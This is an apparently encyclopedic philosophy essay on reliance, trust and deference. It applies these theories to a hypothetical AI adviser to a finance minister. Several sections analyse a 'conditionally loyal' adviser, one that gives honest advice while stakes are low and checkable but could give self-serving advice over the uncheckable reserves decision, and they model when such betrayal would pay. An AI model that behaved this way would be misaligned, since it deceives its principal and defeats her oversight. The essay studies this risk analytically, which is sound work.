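# Reliance, trust and deference to AI advisers

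## What do relying on, trusting and deferring to an adviser mean?

Reliance, trust and deference are three ways for one person to depend on another's judgement. Philosophers study reliance and trust mostly in ethics, where they ask what separates trusting a person from merely counting on them. Deference belongs to social epistemology, the study of how people get knowledge from one another. All three come up wherever an expert advises a layperson. People act on advice from doctors, lawyers and auditors without understanding most of the reasons for it. Lange (2025) notes in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that AI systems increasingly fill the same role in fields such as medical diagnosis and financial risk. The *principal* is the person or body that receives the advice and whose aims it should serve.

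Suppose a finance minister has an AI adviser. For three years it has proposed dates for bond auctions, forecast monthly tax receipts and recommended how much cash the treasury should hold, and it has been right on these several hundred routine decisions. Now the currency is falling, and the adviser recommends that she spend most of the country's foreign reserves within the week to defend the exchange rate. If the defence fails, the reserves are gone. The recommendation rests on a forecast of how thousands of traders will react. Nobody in the ministry can reproduce that forecast, and the crisis will be over before any outside reviewer could report. Since she cannot check the advice, she has to decide whether to accept it based on the adviser's record.

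### Reliance

Relying on someone or something means acting on the supposition that they will behave in a certain way, whatever the cause of that behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* takes the core of this definition from the philosopher Richard Holton, who wrote in 1994 that a person who relies on an event needs only to plan on its happening. They can still doubt that it will happen. A minister relies on a forecast of tax receipts when she schedules a bond auction around it, even if she thinks it has a one in ten chance of being badly wrong and keeps a credit line open for that case.

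People can rely on almost anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the examples of relying on chairs to hold us and on the weather not to turn suddenly cold. People also rely on one another's psychology in unfriendly ways, as when a blackmailer relies on his victim's fear.

Researchers who run experiments on how people use AI advice use the words "trust" and "reliance" to draw a different contrast. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), trust is a user's subjective attitude towards a system, and reliance is behaviour, which an experimenter observes when the user accepts or rejects a recommendation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, makes nearly the same distinction, treating trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability and reliance as acting on the advice. On these definitions,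 a person can rely on a system without trusting it, for example when they think poorly of it but have to use it. The behaviour can also be misleading, because someone who accepts a recommendation may already have agreed with it.

Most philosophers, by contrast, treat trust as a kind of reliance, distinguished by what the person relies on. One minister might take the adviser's recommendation because she is convinced that the adviser serves the country's interests, and another because its advice has always worked. An experimenter who recorded only their choices could not tell them apart. The philosophers' distinction is the one that matters for the reserves decision, because it concerns the risks the minister takes if she accepts the recommendation.

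### Trust as reliance on goodwill

*Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) gives the account of trust that later philosophers have mostly revised or argued against. Annette Baier complained of a "strange silence" about trust in moral philosophy. In her first example, someone has deliberately poisoned some of the food in a shop. Customers who have nowhere else to go keep buying there, and may count on newly appointed security guards to frighten off the next poisoner, so they still rely on other people even though they have stopped trusting them.

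On Baier's account, trust is reliance on other people's *goodwill*, meaning that they act out of concern for the person who trusts them or for what that person cares about. Mere reliance can rest on any other dependable feature of a person, such as habit, fear, anger, or a motive unconnected with the one who relies. Other philosophers replace goodwill with something else, such as a commitment or the trusted person's own interest in keeping up the relationship, but they mostly agree that trust is reliance plus a further element.

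Baier supports the distinction by considering which reactions are fitting when things go wrong. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock for their own less regular ones. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them, because his punctuality was never a service to them. Betrayal is possible only where one person depends on another's goodwill. If a minister relied on her adviser only as Kant's neighbours relied on him, and it failed her, she could complain only that she had made a bad bet.

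Baier first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of goodwill. Someone who trusts another person leaves that person able to do harm, confident that they will not. Baier adds that for this confidence to be reasonable, there must be good grounds for believing in the other's goodwill, "or at least" no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference.

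The minister easily meets the weaker half of that standard, since nothing in several hundred decisions suggests that the adviser is working against her. She meets the stronger half only if those decisions would have looked different had the adviser been working against her.

Trust in Baier's sense also gives the trusted person discretion. She treats trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C and B has some freedom to judge how best to look after C. That freedom has limits, so a babysitter who paints the nursery purple because she thinks it would look better has broken the parents' trust, even if she meant well. Within those limits, A leaves the method to B, as people do with surgeons and plumbers.

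Discretion makes trust useful but also dangerous. Someone who has it can pass off incompetence, negligence or hostile intent as an honest exercise of judgement, keep the other's trust, and go on to do more harm. Baier concludes that trust makes people especially vulnerable to harm that nobody has noticed yet, including disguised ill will. The minister is in much this position. She signs the order, so the adviser formally decides nothing, but if she follows a recommendation she cannot check, the adviser has in practice had the discretion over the reserves.

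### The limits of goodwill

Baier returns to the shop example to consider mixed motives. Customers may *rely* on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him take precautions against poisoning them, since a poisoning would ruin him. Baier says they may also *trust* him to want them unharmed, at least as long as this doesn't get in the way of his wish for more profit.

The shopkeeper's goodwill can be real and still give way when enough money is at stake. On an ordinary day, his concern for his customers and his concern for his takings both give him reason to throw out spoiled meat. Suppose that one morning he learns of a fault in a large and expensive consignment, which he could sell without anyone tracing the illness back to him. The two motives now conflict, and what he does depends on which is stronger. His earlier conduct doesn't show which that is, because he would have acted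 the same way in either case. His customers could have kept a perfect log of twenty years of wholesome food without learning whether his goodwill would hold, and he might not know it himself.

A second example of Baier's adds concealment. In an old-fashioned marriage, the father leaves the daily care of the children to the mother. He is sensible to defer to her judgement if their disagreements are minor or if he has reason to think that she knows better. His trust is sound as long as she uses her discretion to look after the goods he wants looked after, even in ways he does not fully understand or approve of. His trust becomes foolish once he has evidence that she is pursuing different ends, such as raising the children to overthrow everything he stands for.

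In the intermediate case, he suspects her of mixed motives. Baier holds that trust can still be rational here if he is confident that the loyal motives will win. A wife who would lose her home and her children if she were found out will sensibly remain dutiful "until her power position alters". Baier also thinks there is something morally rotten in trust that depends on threats or concealment, and that the powerless have good use for "watchful distrust". The structure of the case also applies to advice. The husband can learn from years of dutiful conduct how his wife acts under the current balance of power, but not how she would act after it shifted.

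An adviser of this sort is *conditionally loyal*. It serves the principal while the stakes are low and its own aims once they are high enough. "Stakes" here means what the adviser would gain if the principal followed bad advice. The shopkeeper stops being loyal at a certain price and the wife at a certain degree of power, but only the wife has been waiting for that moment. Their records could look equally good to an observer.

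Baier also says that if the husband decides that fear alone keeps his wife to her duties, he should cut her discretion to almost nothing, since she could use it to covertly shift the balance of power in her favour. The minister could do something similar with bond auctions by having her staff rework each recommendation before she acts on it. She has no such halfway measure for the reserves, because her staff cannot rework that decision.

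### Deference

Deferring to an adviser means adopting its judgement because it is the adviser's, without checking the reasons for it. *Deferring*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a person adopting someone else's view in preference to their own, or to save the time of forming one. The post distinguishes *epistemic* deferring, where the other person probably knows better, from deferring to authority, where a person is expected to comply with a boss or a law. A minister outranks her adviser, so if she defers to the adviser, her deference is epistemic.

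A person can take advice without deferring to the adviser. If the adviser points out a risk that the minister had missed, and she studies it and changes her mind, she has decided on reasons she examined herself. Deference can also be partial, as when she lets the recommendation tip a decision she already thought was close. Philosophers disagree about how much weight her own reasons should keep once she defers.

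Deference always involves reliance, because a person who adopts a judgement unchecked relies on it being sound. But people can also rely on things that have no judgement to adopt, such as a chair. Whether deference also requires trust is much harder to settle. Baier's examples do not separate the two. She defers to her plumber, for instance, and counts this as trusting him. A minister might reply that she has deferred to her adviser on cash holdings for three years without considering its goodwill, and has done well. But the results of that advice came in within weeks, so she would have noticed a run of bad advice while the losses were small and could have stopped following it. She has no such protection when the results arrive only after the reserves have gone.

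### Competence and willingness

An adviser must be able to find the right answer and willing to pass it on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists reliance on another's competence and reliance on their willingness as separate conditions of trust, alongside vulnerability, and its *Notes to Trust* describe all three as relatively uncontroversial. The same pair appears in work on expertise, where Jäger's (2022) definition in *Epistemic Authority* requires the layperson to believe, correctly, that the authority is "able, and prepared" to help.

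A failure of competence leads to *error*, and a failure of willingness leads to *betrayal*. In *False Authorities*, Jäger (2024) sorts bad advisers along similar lines. Quacks wrongly believe that they are competent. Charlatans do not believe they are competent, or know that they are not, but want others to treat them as experts anyway, so they fail both requirements. "Predatory experts", a term Jäger borrows from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, are competent but use their standing as a cover for abuse. Lackey's main example is Larry Nassar, the team doctor who sexually assaulted hundreds of girls and young women, many of them gymnasts in his care.

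If authority were defined by superior knowledge alone, Nassar would count as a genuine authority for his patients, because he was a trained physician and they were not. Jäger rejects that result because such experts systematically deceive the people they advise. He also requires that an authority's ability to help people reliably show in how the authority actually behaves towards them.

The minister might be unable to tell error from betrayal after the event. The adviser may misjudge the traders, or it may judge them correctly and recommend the defence anyway because a different outcome suits some aim of its own. The reserves are gone in both cases, and the explanation she receives could be the same. But errors would tend to occur where a problem is hard or unfamiliar, regardless of who benefits, while betrayals would tend to occur where the adviser has something to gain.

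Betrayal can be a concern even when the adviser is a computer system. Lange lists freedom from social and economic pressure among the attractions of letting AI judgements replace one's own, a view he goes on to reject. The minister's adviser draws no salary and owns no bonds, which removes some familiar sources of *divergent aims*, meaning aims that would in some situations favour an outcome worse for the principal, but there may be others. Whether an AI system could have goodwill in Baier's sense is a separate dispute. The minister has a difficulty either way if something in how the system selects its advice could favour a result other than the one she wants.

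For any decision *x*, let *c*(*x*) be the chance that the adviser works out the right answer, and let *w*(*x*) be the chance that it recommends that answer once it has worked it out. Leaving lucky guesses aside, the chance of good advice is *c*(*x*) × *w*(*x*). If this product averages 0.98 over the routine decisions, neither factor can average less than 0.98, because a product of two chances is never larger than either of them. A good record is therefore strong evidence that the adviser is both competent and willing to recommend the right answer on those decisions.

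But both quantities depend on *x*. The decision about the reserves is harder than setting an auction date, so *c* may be lower there. Anyone with an interest in the outcome also has far more to gain from it, so *w* may be lower too. *w* may not have declined beforehand, just as the shopkeeper's customers saw no decline before the bad consignment arrived. The minister has several hundred observations of the product of *c* and *w* from decisions where difficulty and temptation were both small, and she needs to know its value for one decision where both are large.

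## Is goodwill what separates trust from reliance?

Once an adviser has found the right answer, whether it will share that answer depends on its motives. The minister could choose not to examine those motives, reasoning that several hundred good recommendations are good whatever lay behind them. Some philosophers hold a theory of trust close to this attitude, but most rival theories reject it.

### Views on which any motive will do

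The philosopher Karen Jones uses "risk-assessment views" for theories on which people trust someone whenever they think relying on her is low-risk and rely on her for that reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trustworthy person on these views only has to be willing to do what others count on her to do. Her motive doesn't matter as long as it is likely to exist and to last, so she could act from fear as well as affection. The minister would then only have to estimate the chance that the adviser lets her down, and could trust the adviser if that chance was low enough.

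Critics such as Jones object that this makes trust no different from reliance. Cogley, in *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, borrows Baier's example of an advertiser who relies on customers to respond to attractive young models. The advertiser may run very little risk, but a customer who buys nothing hasn't betrayed her.

A risk-assessment theorist could accept this and answer that feelings of betrayal have no bearing on whether to rely on someone. The minister may well be satisfied with that answer, but she still has to estimate how likely the advice is to be honest, and she can't do so directly because none of the adviser's past decisions resembled this one. She has to ask what kept the advice honest when little was at stake and whether the same thing would keep it honest now. So even if motives aren't part of the definition of trust, she needs to know about them to make that estimate.

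### Trust in another person's self-interest

On Russell Hardin's "encapsulated interest" account, trustworthy people act from self-interest. They want to maintain their relationship with the person who trusts them, so they have reason to count that person's interests among their own. A supplier who hopes for next year's order, for example, has reason to care whether this year's goods work. The account is good at explaining trust between people who know little about each other's motives beyond where their self-interest lies.

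The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of an employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants them nearby while he daydreams about having sex with them. He looks after enough of their interests to keep them, so he meets Hardin's conditions. But the women also have an interest in not being sexual objects to him, and he can ignore that one and still keep them because they don't know about the daydreams. If they learned why he employed them, they would deny that he was trustworthy.

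Hardin could partly answer this, because he treats trust as a relation between two people and a particular action. He could say that the women may trust their employer to pay them fairly without trusting him in every respect. This preserves his definition, but the women still can't tell from their employer's behaviour which of their interests he has taken on. A wish to keep up a relationship protects only those interests whose neglect would be discovered and would damage the relationship. An adviser that wanted to keep its position would take care over tax forecasts, which the treasury can soon compare with actual receipts, but it would have no such reason to take care over anything the minister could never find out about.

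### Objections to goodwill

For Baier, the employer is untrustworthy because he doesn't care about the women or what they care about. Her account explains the case easily, but critics have argued that people can trust without presuming goodwill and can rely on goodwill without trusting.

Trust in strangers is the usual example of trust without goodwill. A traveller who asks a passer-by for directions doesn't assume the passer-by is fond of her. In her early work, Jones answered this example by widening goodwill to include benevolence and conscientiousness as well as friendly feeling, so the traveller only has to think the passer-by conscientious. Other philosophers drop goodwill and say that the traveller presumes the stranger's commitment to common decency. Critics reply that this moralises trust, because a trustworthy person needn't have a moral motive.

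Richard Holton argued against Baier with the example of a confidence trickster, who relies on his victim's goodwill to get her money but doesn't trust her. Jones's 1996 account adds a condition that might seem to exclude him. She held that trusting someone means being optimistic that their goodwill and competence will extend to our dealings with them, and also expecting them to be moved "directly and favorably" by the thought that we are counting on them. This added condition explains why trust can be unwelcome. Few people mind a reputation for kindness, but they may well mind being counted on.

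Cogley argues that the trickster meets this condition too. He imagines the fraudster Bernard Madoff telling a potential investor that he has raised most of the capital for a deal, but that the opportunity will be lost without her money. Madoff chose this story because he believes the thought that he is counting on her will move her. Yet if she turns him down, he has no grounds for feeling betrayed, and we would expect him to look for another victim. Cogley therefore proposes that trust includes the belief that one is entitled to the other person's goodwill, as friends are entitled to each other's, and Madoff knows that he isn't entitled to his victim's.

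The solution settles whether Madoff trusts his investors, but it would not have helped them decide whether to trust him. They were entitled to goodwill from him as their friend and financial adviser, and they believed they had it. The minister is likewise entitled to her adviser's loyalty, but that is no evidence that she will get it.

Jones later dropped goodwill from her account of trust altogether. If goodwill means friendly feeling, people often trust without it. But if it also covers conscientiousness and other such motives, she wrote in 2012, it becomes a "meaningless catchall", meaning only that the trusted person has some positive motive, which may have nothing to do with the truster.

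In her earlier account, Jones allowed that other considerations may sometimes outweigh the thought that someone is counting on us. But she held that if we expected them to outweigh it reliably, we would not be trusting. With a conditionally loyal adviser, we would expect this only above a certain level of temptation. If the minister knew that level, she could sensibly trust the adviser with bond auctions but not with the reserves.

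### Readiness to feel betrayed

Holton thought the difference between trust and reliance lies in the attitude of the person who trusts. He held that trusting someone involves taking a "participant stance" towards her, which means treating her as a person responsible for her actions and not simply as an object. This includes being ready to feel betrayed if she lets us down. The trickster isn't ready to feel betrayed by his victim, so he doesn't trust her.

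Katherine Hawley objected that people can rely on one another from within this stance without trusting. Suppose she cooks dinner every night and her partner comes to rely on it. He regards her as a responsible person, but if he also knows that she would hate dinner to become a matter of trust, he needn't feel betrayed on a night when she doesn't cook. Jones raised a related difficulty. Feeling betrayed would be out of place if someone failed us by accident, and Holton's account doesn't make clear what would justify the feeling in other cases.

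Margaret Urban Walker extended the account in a way that might answer them. On her version, the person who trusts has both a *predictive* expectation about what the other will do and a *normative* expectation that she will act as she should. Betrayal is a failure to meet the normative expectation. Walker allows a trustworthy person almost any motive, including pride in her role and fear of penalties, so an adviser that served the minister only from fear could count as trustworthy as long as it did what it should.

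In Holton's example, a climber can take either his partner's hand or a rope, and thinks them equally reliable. He has an extra reason to take the hand, because trusting his partner moves their relationship forward. Since Holton stipulates equal reliability, the climber's trust gives him no information about whether the hand will hold. Similarly, the minister could adopt the participant stance towards her adviser without becoming better informed about its advice.

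### Responding to someone's reliance

Pettit (2004), in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, distinguishes trust from mere reliance by its effect on the person trusted. On his account, to trust someone in the full sense is to rely on her openly, expecting that this will give her more reason and more motive to prove reliable. The truster may expect this because he believes that she is trustworthy, or because he believes that she wants esteem and will respond to the good opinion that trust communicates. Pettit doubts that either belief can rationally support trust between people whose only contact is over the Internet.

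The effect seems to be real. Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo (2007), in *The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust*, call a person "trust responsive" if she fulfils trust because she believes that the other person trusts her. They measured how confident the truster was that the second participant would fulfil the trust, then gave the second participant evidence about this and asked her how confident she thought the truster was. They designed the experiment to separate trust responsiveness from other causes of trustworthy behaviour, such as perceived kindness, perceived need and a dislike of inequality, and found that trust responsiveness was strong. They also tested it under different payoffs, though the stakes in a laboratory are far smaller than a country's foreign reserves.

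Jones's later account is similar. It holds that if someone is counting on a trustworthy person to do something, she treats that as a compelling reason to do it. She may act from love, duty or conscientiousness, but indifference and ill will are incompatible with trustworthiness, since an indifferent person is unlikely to treat other people's reliance as a reason for anything. One difficulty is that nobody can respond to reliance she doesn't know about, and Baier thought that people often trust others who are unaware of it. A defender could call those cases mere reliance, but would then have to say the same about a large part of everyday life.

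This mechanism would work only if the minister made her reliance plain. If she tells the adviser that the reserves depend on its recommendation and that nobody can check it, she gives a loyal adviser more reason to take care. But an adviser with aims that differ from hers would learn from the same message that bad advice would succeed.

### Commitment without a required motive

Hawley thought that a theory like Walker's should also explain when normative expectations of someone are appropriate. She answered that the other person must have a *commitment*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with her example of a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch to work because she misjudges quantities. A man who eats her leftovers relies on her but doesn't trust her to feed him. If the two enjoyed eating together, and she told him the next day's menu and he said how much he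 looked forward to it, he could reasonably expect an apology on a day when he went hungry.

Hawley holds that to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet it. To distrust her is to believe that she has the commitment but not rely on her to meet it. This explains how people can distrust someone who is merely careless, which a goodwill account has trouble explaining if it takes distrust to involve expecting ill will. On Hawley's account, a trustworthy person's motive doesn't matter as long as she keeps her commitments, and she needn't even keep them because they are commitments.

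Andrew Kirton's counterexample concerns a navy veteran who was an enlisted man when his ship sank. The rescuers had a duty to save officers first, even though the officers were relatively safe on lifeboats while the enlisted men struggled in the water. The veteran trusted the rescuers to ignore this duty, and so to act against their commitment. He felt betrayed when they followed it and nearly let him drown.

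Hawley counts implicit and even unwelcome commitments, so she could answer that the rescuers also had an unspoken commitment to help whoever was in most danger. But the more commitments she counts, the less we can predict from the fact that someone has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises this objection to her account about implicit or unwelcome commitments in particular.

The veteran wanted his rescuers to respond to his needs, and Hinchman's *On the Risks of Resting Assured* (2017) makes such responsiveness central to trust. In one example, a hiker, Andrew, asks Bernice to carry a leaf he likes. She rolls her eyes, accepts it and puts it in her pack with sarcastic care. Hinchman holds that if her contempt for his needs is genuine, Andrew can rationally rely on her to keep the leaf safe but can't rationally trust her with it. This depends on how she is disposed to act, whatever her true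 feelings. If someone's needs change unexpectedly, the person they trust may also have to disappoint their expectations to avoid betraying them.

Advice raises the same problem. Suppose the adviser is committed to keeping the exchange rate within a certain band. It could fully meet this commitment by recommending that the minister spend the last of the reserves, even if she would be better off letting the currency fall. An adviser that responded to her needs would tell her so.

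### Trust as a belief about what someone would do

Most of these accounts treat trust as a special form of reliance, but Kelsall argues that trust doesn't require reliance. In one example, Sarah needs a cat sitter and thinks her friends Tom and Anna are equally competent and willing. She asks Tom because he lives on her street. She relies only on Tom, but it would be strange to conclude that she doesn't trust Anna. In another example, a regulator has to apply the same rules to three organisations and imposes tight ones because one of the three is untrustworthy. Kelsall argues that the regulator still trusts the other two, since it believes they would behave well without the rules.

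People can also rely on someone without trusting them. Suppose Sam's partner has cheated on him, and they decide to stay together. He stops himself from checking up on her, because that would keep the relationship from recovering, but he has serious doubts about whether she will be faithful. On Kelsall's view, Sam relies on her in the way that people who trust do, but he doesn't trust her yet, though he may come to trust her again if she keeps her promises.

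Kelsall concludes that trusting someone to do something means believing that, if you relied on them to keep a commitment to do it, they would. Kelsall distinguishes this belief from actually relying on someone to keep a commitment, or "trusting reliance", which can rest on hope or fear of being alone as well as on trust. An obvious objection is that this account cuts the link between trust and betrayal, because nobody can betray a person who merely holds a belief about them. Kelsall replies that trust disposes people towards trusting reliance, which makes them vulnerable to betrayal. If Sam relies on his partner to be faithful without trusting her, she still betrays him by cheating again.

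If the minister has no better source of advice, she may, like Sam, follow the recommendation while doubting it. To trust the adviser in Kelsall's sense, she would have to believe that it would serve her if she relied on it for advice about the reserves. Her experience with its work on bond auctions, which her staff can redo, supports that belief only if the adviser would act the same way when nobody could check.

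### When betrayal becomes very profitable

The motives in these accounts differ in how well they hold up as the stakes rise. Let *G* be what the adviser would gain, in terms of its own aims, if the minister followed bad advice, and let *D* be what she would lose. Suppose that, in some common unit, *G* is 1 and *D* is 2 for a routine auction, while *G* is 1,000 and *D* is 5,000 for the reserves. Suppose also that the adviser has had several hundred chances to gain 1 and has never taken one.

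On Hardin's account, the adviser shows this restraint to protect a relationship worth some amount *R* to it. Betrayal ends the relationship only if the minister finds out, so if the probability of that is *p*, the adviser stays loyal as long as the gain *G* is less than *p* × *R*. With *R* at 200 and *p* at one half, it will pass up any gain below 100. It could behave perfectly at auctions for thirty years and still betray her over the reserves. Both *p* and *R* may also be lower in a crisis, because a failed defence of the currency could pass for an honest error, and a government that has lost its reserves may soon be out of office, which would end the relationship.

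An adviser with goodwill has more reason to hold back when the minister has more to lose. Suppose it gives her losses a weight *a* relative to its own gains, so it stays loyal as long as *G* is less than *a* × *D*. It passed up a gain of 1 that would have lost her 2, which shows that *a* is greater than one half. Staying loyal over the reserves only requires *a* to be greater than one fifth. If the minister knew that this goodwill explained the record, she could expect the adviser to stay loyal in the crisis, even though the temptation is a thousand times greater.

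She would be assuming, though, that the adviser had recognised its chances to gain at her expense and declined them. Baier's shopkeeper faced no such choice on ordinary days, so his record is no evidence about *a*. She would also be assuming that concern for other people keeps pace with what they stand to lose, and it may not. A man who would give up an evening to save his neighbour a day's work might not give up a fortune to save the neighbour a larger one. If the adviser's goodwill levels off like this, a large enough gain will outweigh it.

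Hawley deliberately leaves open what makes the adviser keep its commitment, and we can't derive a prediction from her account without knowing that. Breaking a commitment might carry a fixed penalty for the adviser, such as the shame many people feel. We could then conclude from the auctions only that this penalty is greater than 1. But some people don't weigh a promise against what they could gain by breaking it, and if the adviser treated its commitment that way, the size of *G* would make no difference. Both kinds of adviser would have the same record at auctions.

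The wish for esteem, one of Pettit's two grounds for trust, works much like Hardin's motive, because an adviser that betrays the minister undetected keeps her good opinion. The responsiveness Jones describes might grow stronger as the minister depends more on the adviser, or it might fail above some level of temptation. Holton's account doesn't predict how the adviser will behave, because a readiness to feel betrayed is the minister's attitude.

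### Resentment and robustness

Suppose the minister can choose between two equally competent advisers. One is a person who cares about her country, and the other is a mechanism without a will, which it would make no sense to resent. If both would recommend the right answer at every level of *G* and *D*, she has equally good reason to defer to either. Now suppose both advisers are people, and one would sell her out for 1,000 while the other would not do so for any sum. She would be entitled to resent a betrayal by either, but she badly needs to know which one would sell her out for 1,000.

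The minister can therefore decide whether to defer without settling whether resentment would be fitting, but she needs to know how robust the adviser's motive is, meaning how far it would keep producing good advice as the situation changed. A follower of Holton might object that the prospect of resentment influences people, who often do what they're trusted to do because they don't want others to feel let down. That is true of many people, but the wish to avoid resentment is then one more motive, and the minister still has to ask how much temptation it would withstand and whether it would operate if nobody found out.

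Knowing the kind of motive isn't enough either, because a weak concern for the minister could give way sooner than a strong interest in keeping her as a client. But the kind of motive affects what she can infer from an adviser's good conduct when the stakes are low. An adviser's concern for her can grow with what she stands to lose by following its advice, whereas the value of keeping her as a client stays the same.

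## When should an adviser's judgement replace one's own?

Suppose for now that the adviser always gives the minister its honest opinion. She has her own opinions about the currency and has to decide what to do with them once she has heard the recommendation. *Preemption* is the view that an authority's judgement should replace her own reasons. The *total evidence view* is that she should treat the authority's judgement as one strong reason and weigh it together with her own.

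### The track-record argument

The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who was writing about political authority. Lackey (2018) quotes it in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* before attacking it. Raz imagines a range of cases in which he is wrong more often than some authority. In each case he first makes up his own mind, and if the authority disagrees, he gives its side some extra weight, which sometimes changes his mind. His rate of mistakes falls to the authority's rate in the cases where he ends up endorsing its judgement, but stays as high as it was in those where he still contradicts it. Raz concludes that he can reach the authority's level "only by allowing the authority's judgment to pre-empt mine altogether".

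Linda Zagzebski applied this argument to belief. She holds that when an authority believes something, a layperson has a reason to believe it too, and that this reason replaces the layperson's other reasons. The layperson still knows the other reasons but doesn't use them to decide what to believe. Similarly, a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it knows that she is in a hurry and that tickets are expensive, but she doesn't base her decision on either fact. On Zagzebski's main test, people should treat someone as an authority if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what that person believes than by working it out themselves.

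Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and the subject predicts the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green on about three quarters of the trials, so they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Someone who usually follows a good adviser but sometimes follows her own hunches loses accuracy in the same way.

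Lackey rejects the argument but gives an example that makes it attractive. Suppose she knows that she is bad at recognising sexism and that a colleague is excellent at it. If she weighs the colleague's opinion against her own impressions, she may favour her impressions, and the judgement she uses to weigh them may itself be sexist. A minister who has staked her career on a strong currency has a similar reason to distrust her own weighing of the evidence.

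### A worked example

We can check Raz's reasoning on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the defence of the currency will succeed. Suppose both answers are equally likely beforehand and, whichever is true, the adviser gets it right 90% of the time and the minister 70%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely.

Both are then right on 63% of such questions (0.9 × 0.7) and both are wrong on 3% (0.1 × 0.3). Only the adviser is right on 27%, and only the minister on 7%. They agree on 66% of questions, and their shared answer is right about 95% of the time (63/66). They disagree on the other 34%, where the adviser is right about 79% of the time (27/34).

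If the minister only wants to give the right answer, she should therefore always give the adviser's, as Raz's view implies. If she instead sticks to her own view in a randomly chosen fraction *q* of their disagreements, her accuracy is 0.90 − 0.20*q*, which falls to 80% if she does this in half of them.

But her own opinion still changes how confident she should be. If she replaced her reasons with the adviser's verdict, she would be 90% confident whether or not she had agreed with it. She should instead be about 95% confident when they agree and 79% when they disagree.

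This difference can change what she does. Suppose the adviser predicts that the defence will succeed, and that she would lose five times as much from a failed defence as she would gain from a successful one. Spending the reserves is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above five in six, or about 83%. A minister who had discarded her own opinion would spend them whether or not she had independently expected success, but one who had kept it would spend them only if she had.

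Raz's conclusion is more convincing for actions than for beliefs, because a driver either stops at the light or doesn't, while confidence comes in degrees. Arnon Keren accepts preemption but argues in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) that Zagzebski's justification of it fails because she overlooks differences between practical and epistemic authority.

### Outweighing and double counting

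Lackey objects that even if we should always follow an authority, we needn't do so preemptively. We could instead treat its testimony as a reason strong enough to always outweigh our own. The worked example has this structure. The adviser's verdict multiplies the odds of an answer by 9 and the minister's by 7/3, so the odds are 21 to 1 when they agree and 27 to 7 in the adviser's favour when they disagree. The adviser's answer is therefore always the more likely one, but the minister's opinion still affects how likely it is.

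According to Jäger, Katherine Dormandy makes a more general version of this point. If a layperson has an independent reason to believe what an authority believes, that reason and the authority's opinion together support the belief better than the authority's opinion does alone.

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend preemption with an argument that Hexsel sets out in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*. A layperson has reason to think that the authority is better than she is at collecting and evaluating evidence. If she gives any of the evidence further weight herself, her confidence will differ from the authority's. That would be irrational, because she has reason to think that her confidence is then less accurate than the authority's. Lackey answers that she could give the evidence some weight and still agree with the authority. Hexsel replies that this works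 for plain belief, but that any weight would shift a precise degree of confidence.

Whether Constantin and Grundmann are right about the minister depends on whether the adviser has already used her reasons. In the worked example it hasn't, because her errors are independent of the adviser's. Suppose instead that the adviser has read every memo behind her opinion. The adviser is still right 90% of the time and the minister 70%, but they share more mistakes, so both are wrong on 7.5% of questions instead of 3%. They then agree on 75% of questions, and the adviser is right 90% of the time whether they agree or not. Her opinion now adds nothing, and if she let it raise her confidence, she would be counting the same evidence twice.

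Constantin and Grundmann's version of preemption allows for this by letting a layperson still use evidence that she has reason to think the authority ignored, as well as evidence from outside its field. Jäger doubts that she can usually assume the authority has considered her other evidence. He retells an anecdote by the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully calculated that he should fly a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him that 5,500 feet was enough and that he should take a different route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed him, but had no way of knowing whether the instructor had considered his reasons. The minister could partly avoid this problem by telling the adviser her reasons and asking it again.

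In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), Lackey concludes that we should never believe preemptively. Jäger and Dormandy allow it in some cases, such as when the layperson is clueless and knows that the authority is very reliable. The arithmetic supports them here, because if the minister were right only half the time, no better than a coin toss, her opinion would not change the adviser's 90% chance of being right.

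### Exceptions for outrageous advice

Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. She argues that the patient can be surer that this is wrong than that the doctor is a good guide to his health, so he may stop treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that the advice seems outrageous only because of other things the patient knows about pills. If preemption stops him from using that knowledge, he can't recognise the advice as outrageous. If he does use it, he is weighing the advice against other evidence, which preemption rules out.

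Lackey also suggests policies that she thinks would do better than always following an authority, such as following it except when one is certain it is wrong. Hexsel, drawing on Grundmann, objects that laypeople are often certain of falsehoods, sometimes because they know so little about the subject.

Either of them could be right about the minister. Suppose she feels certain about one question in ten. Trusting her certainty over the adviser would raise her overall accuracy from 90% to 90.5% if she is right on 95% of those questions, but lower it to 89% if she is right on only 80%. Lackey's policy therefore works only for someone whose certainty is more reliable than the adviser. The minister could find out whether hers is by writing down her own answers before she hears the adviser's.

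Grundmann argues in *Preemptive Authority* that outrageousness alone isn't a reason to reject an expert's judgement, because some outrageous judgements are true. According to Jäger, Grundmann thinks laypeople can reject a judgement on other grounds, such as disagreement from other authorities, a logical mistake, or a conflict with what another discipline has established. These grounds would probably be enough to reject the 4,000 pills. They would help the minister less, since a recommendation to defend a currency isn't outrageous and other experts don't have time to study it.

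Lackey's own view is that an expert is like a witness in court. Jurors weigh the witness's testimony alongside everything else they have heard, and they can judge how well she explains her reasons and answers questions. This approach suits decisions that a layperson can understand with help. But the minister's adviser can't explain its forecast in terms that anyone in the ministry could check, and a fluent explanation might persuade the minister even if it were wrong.

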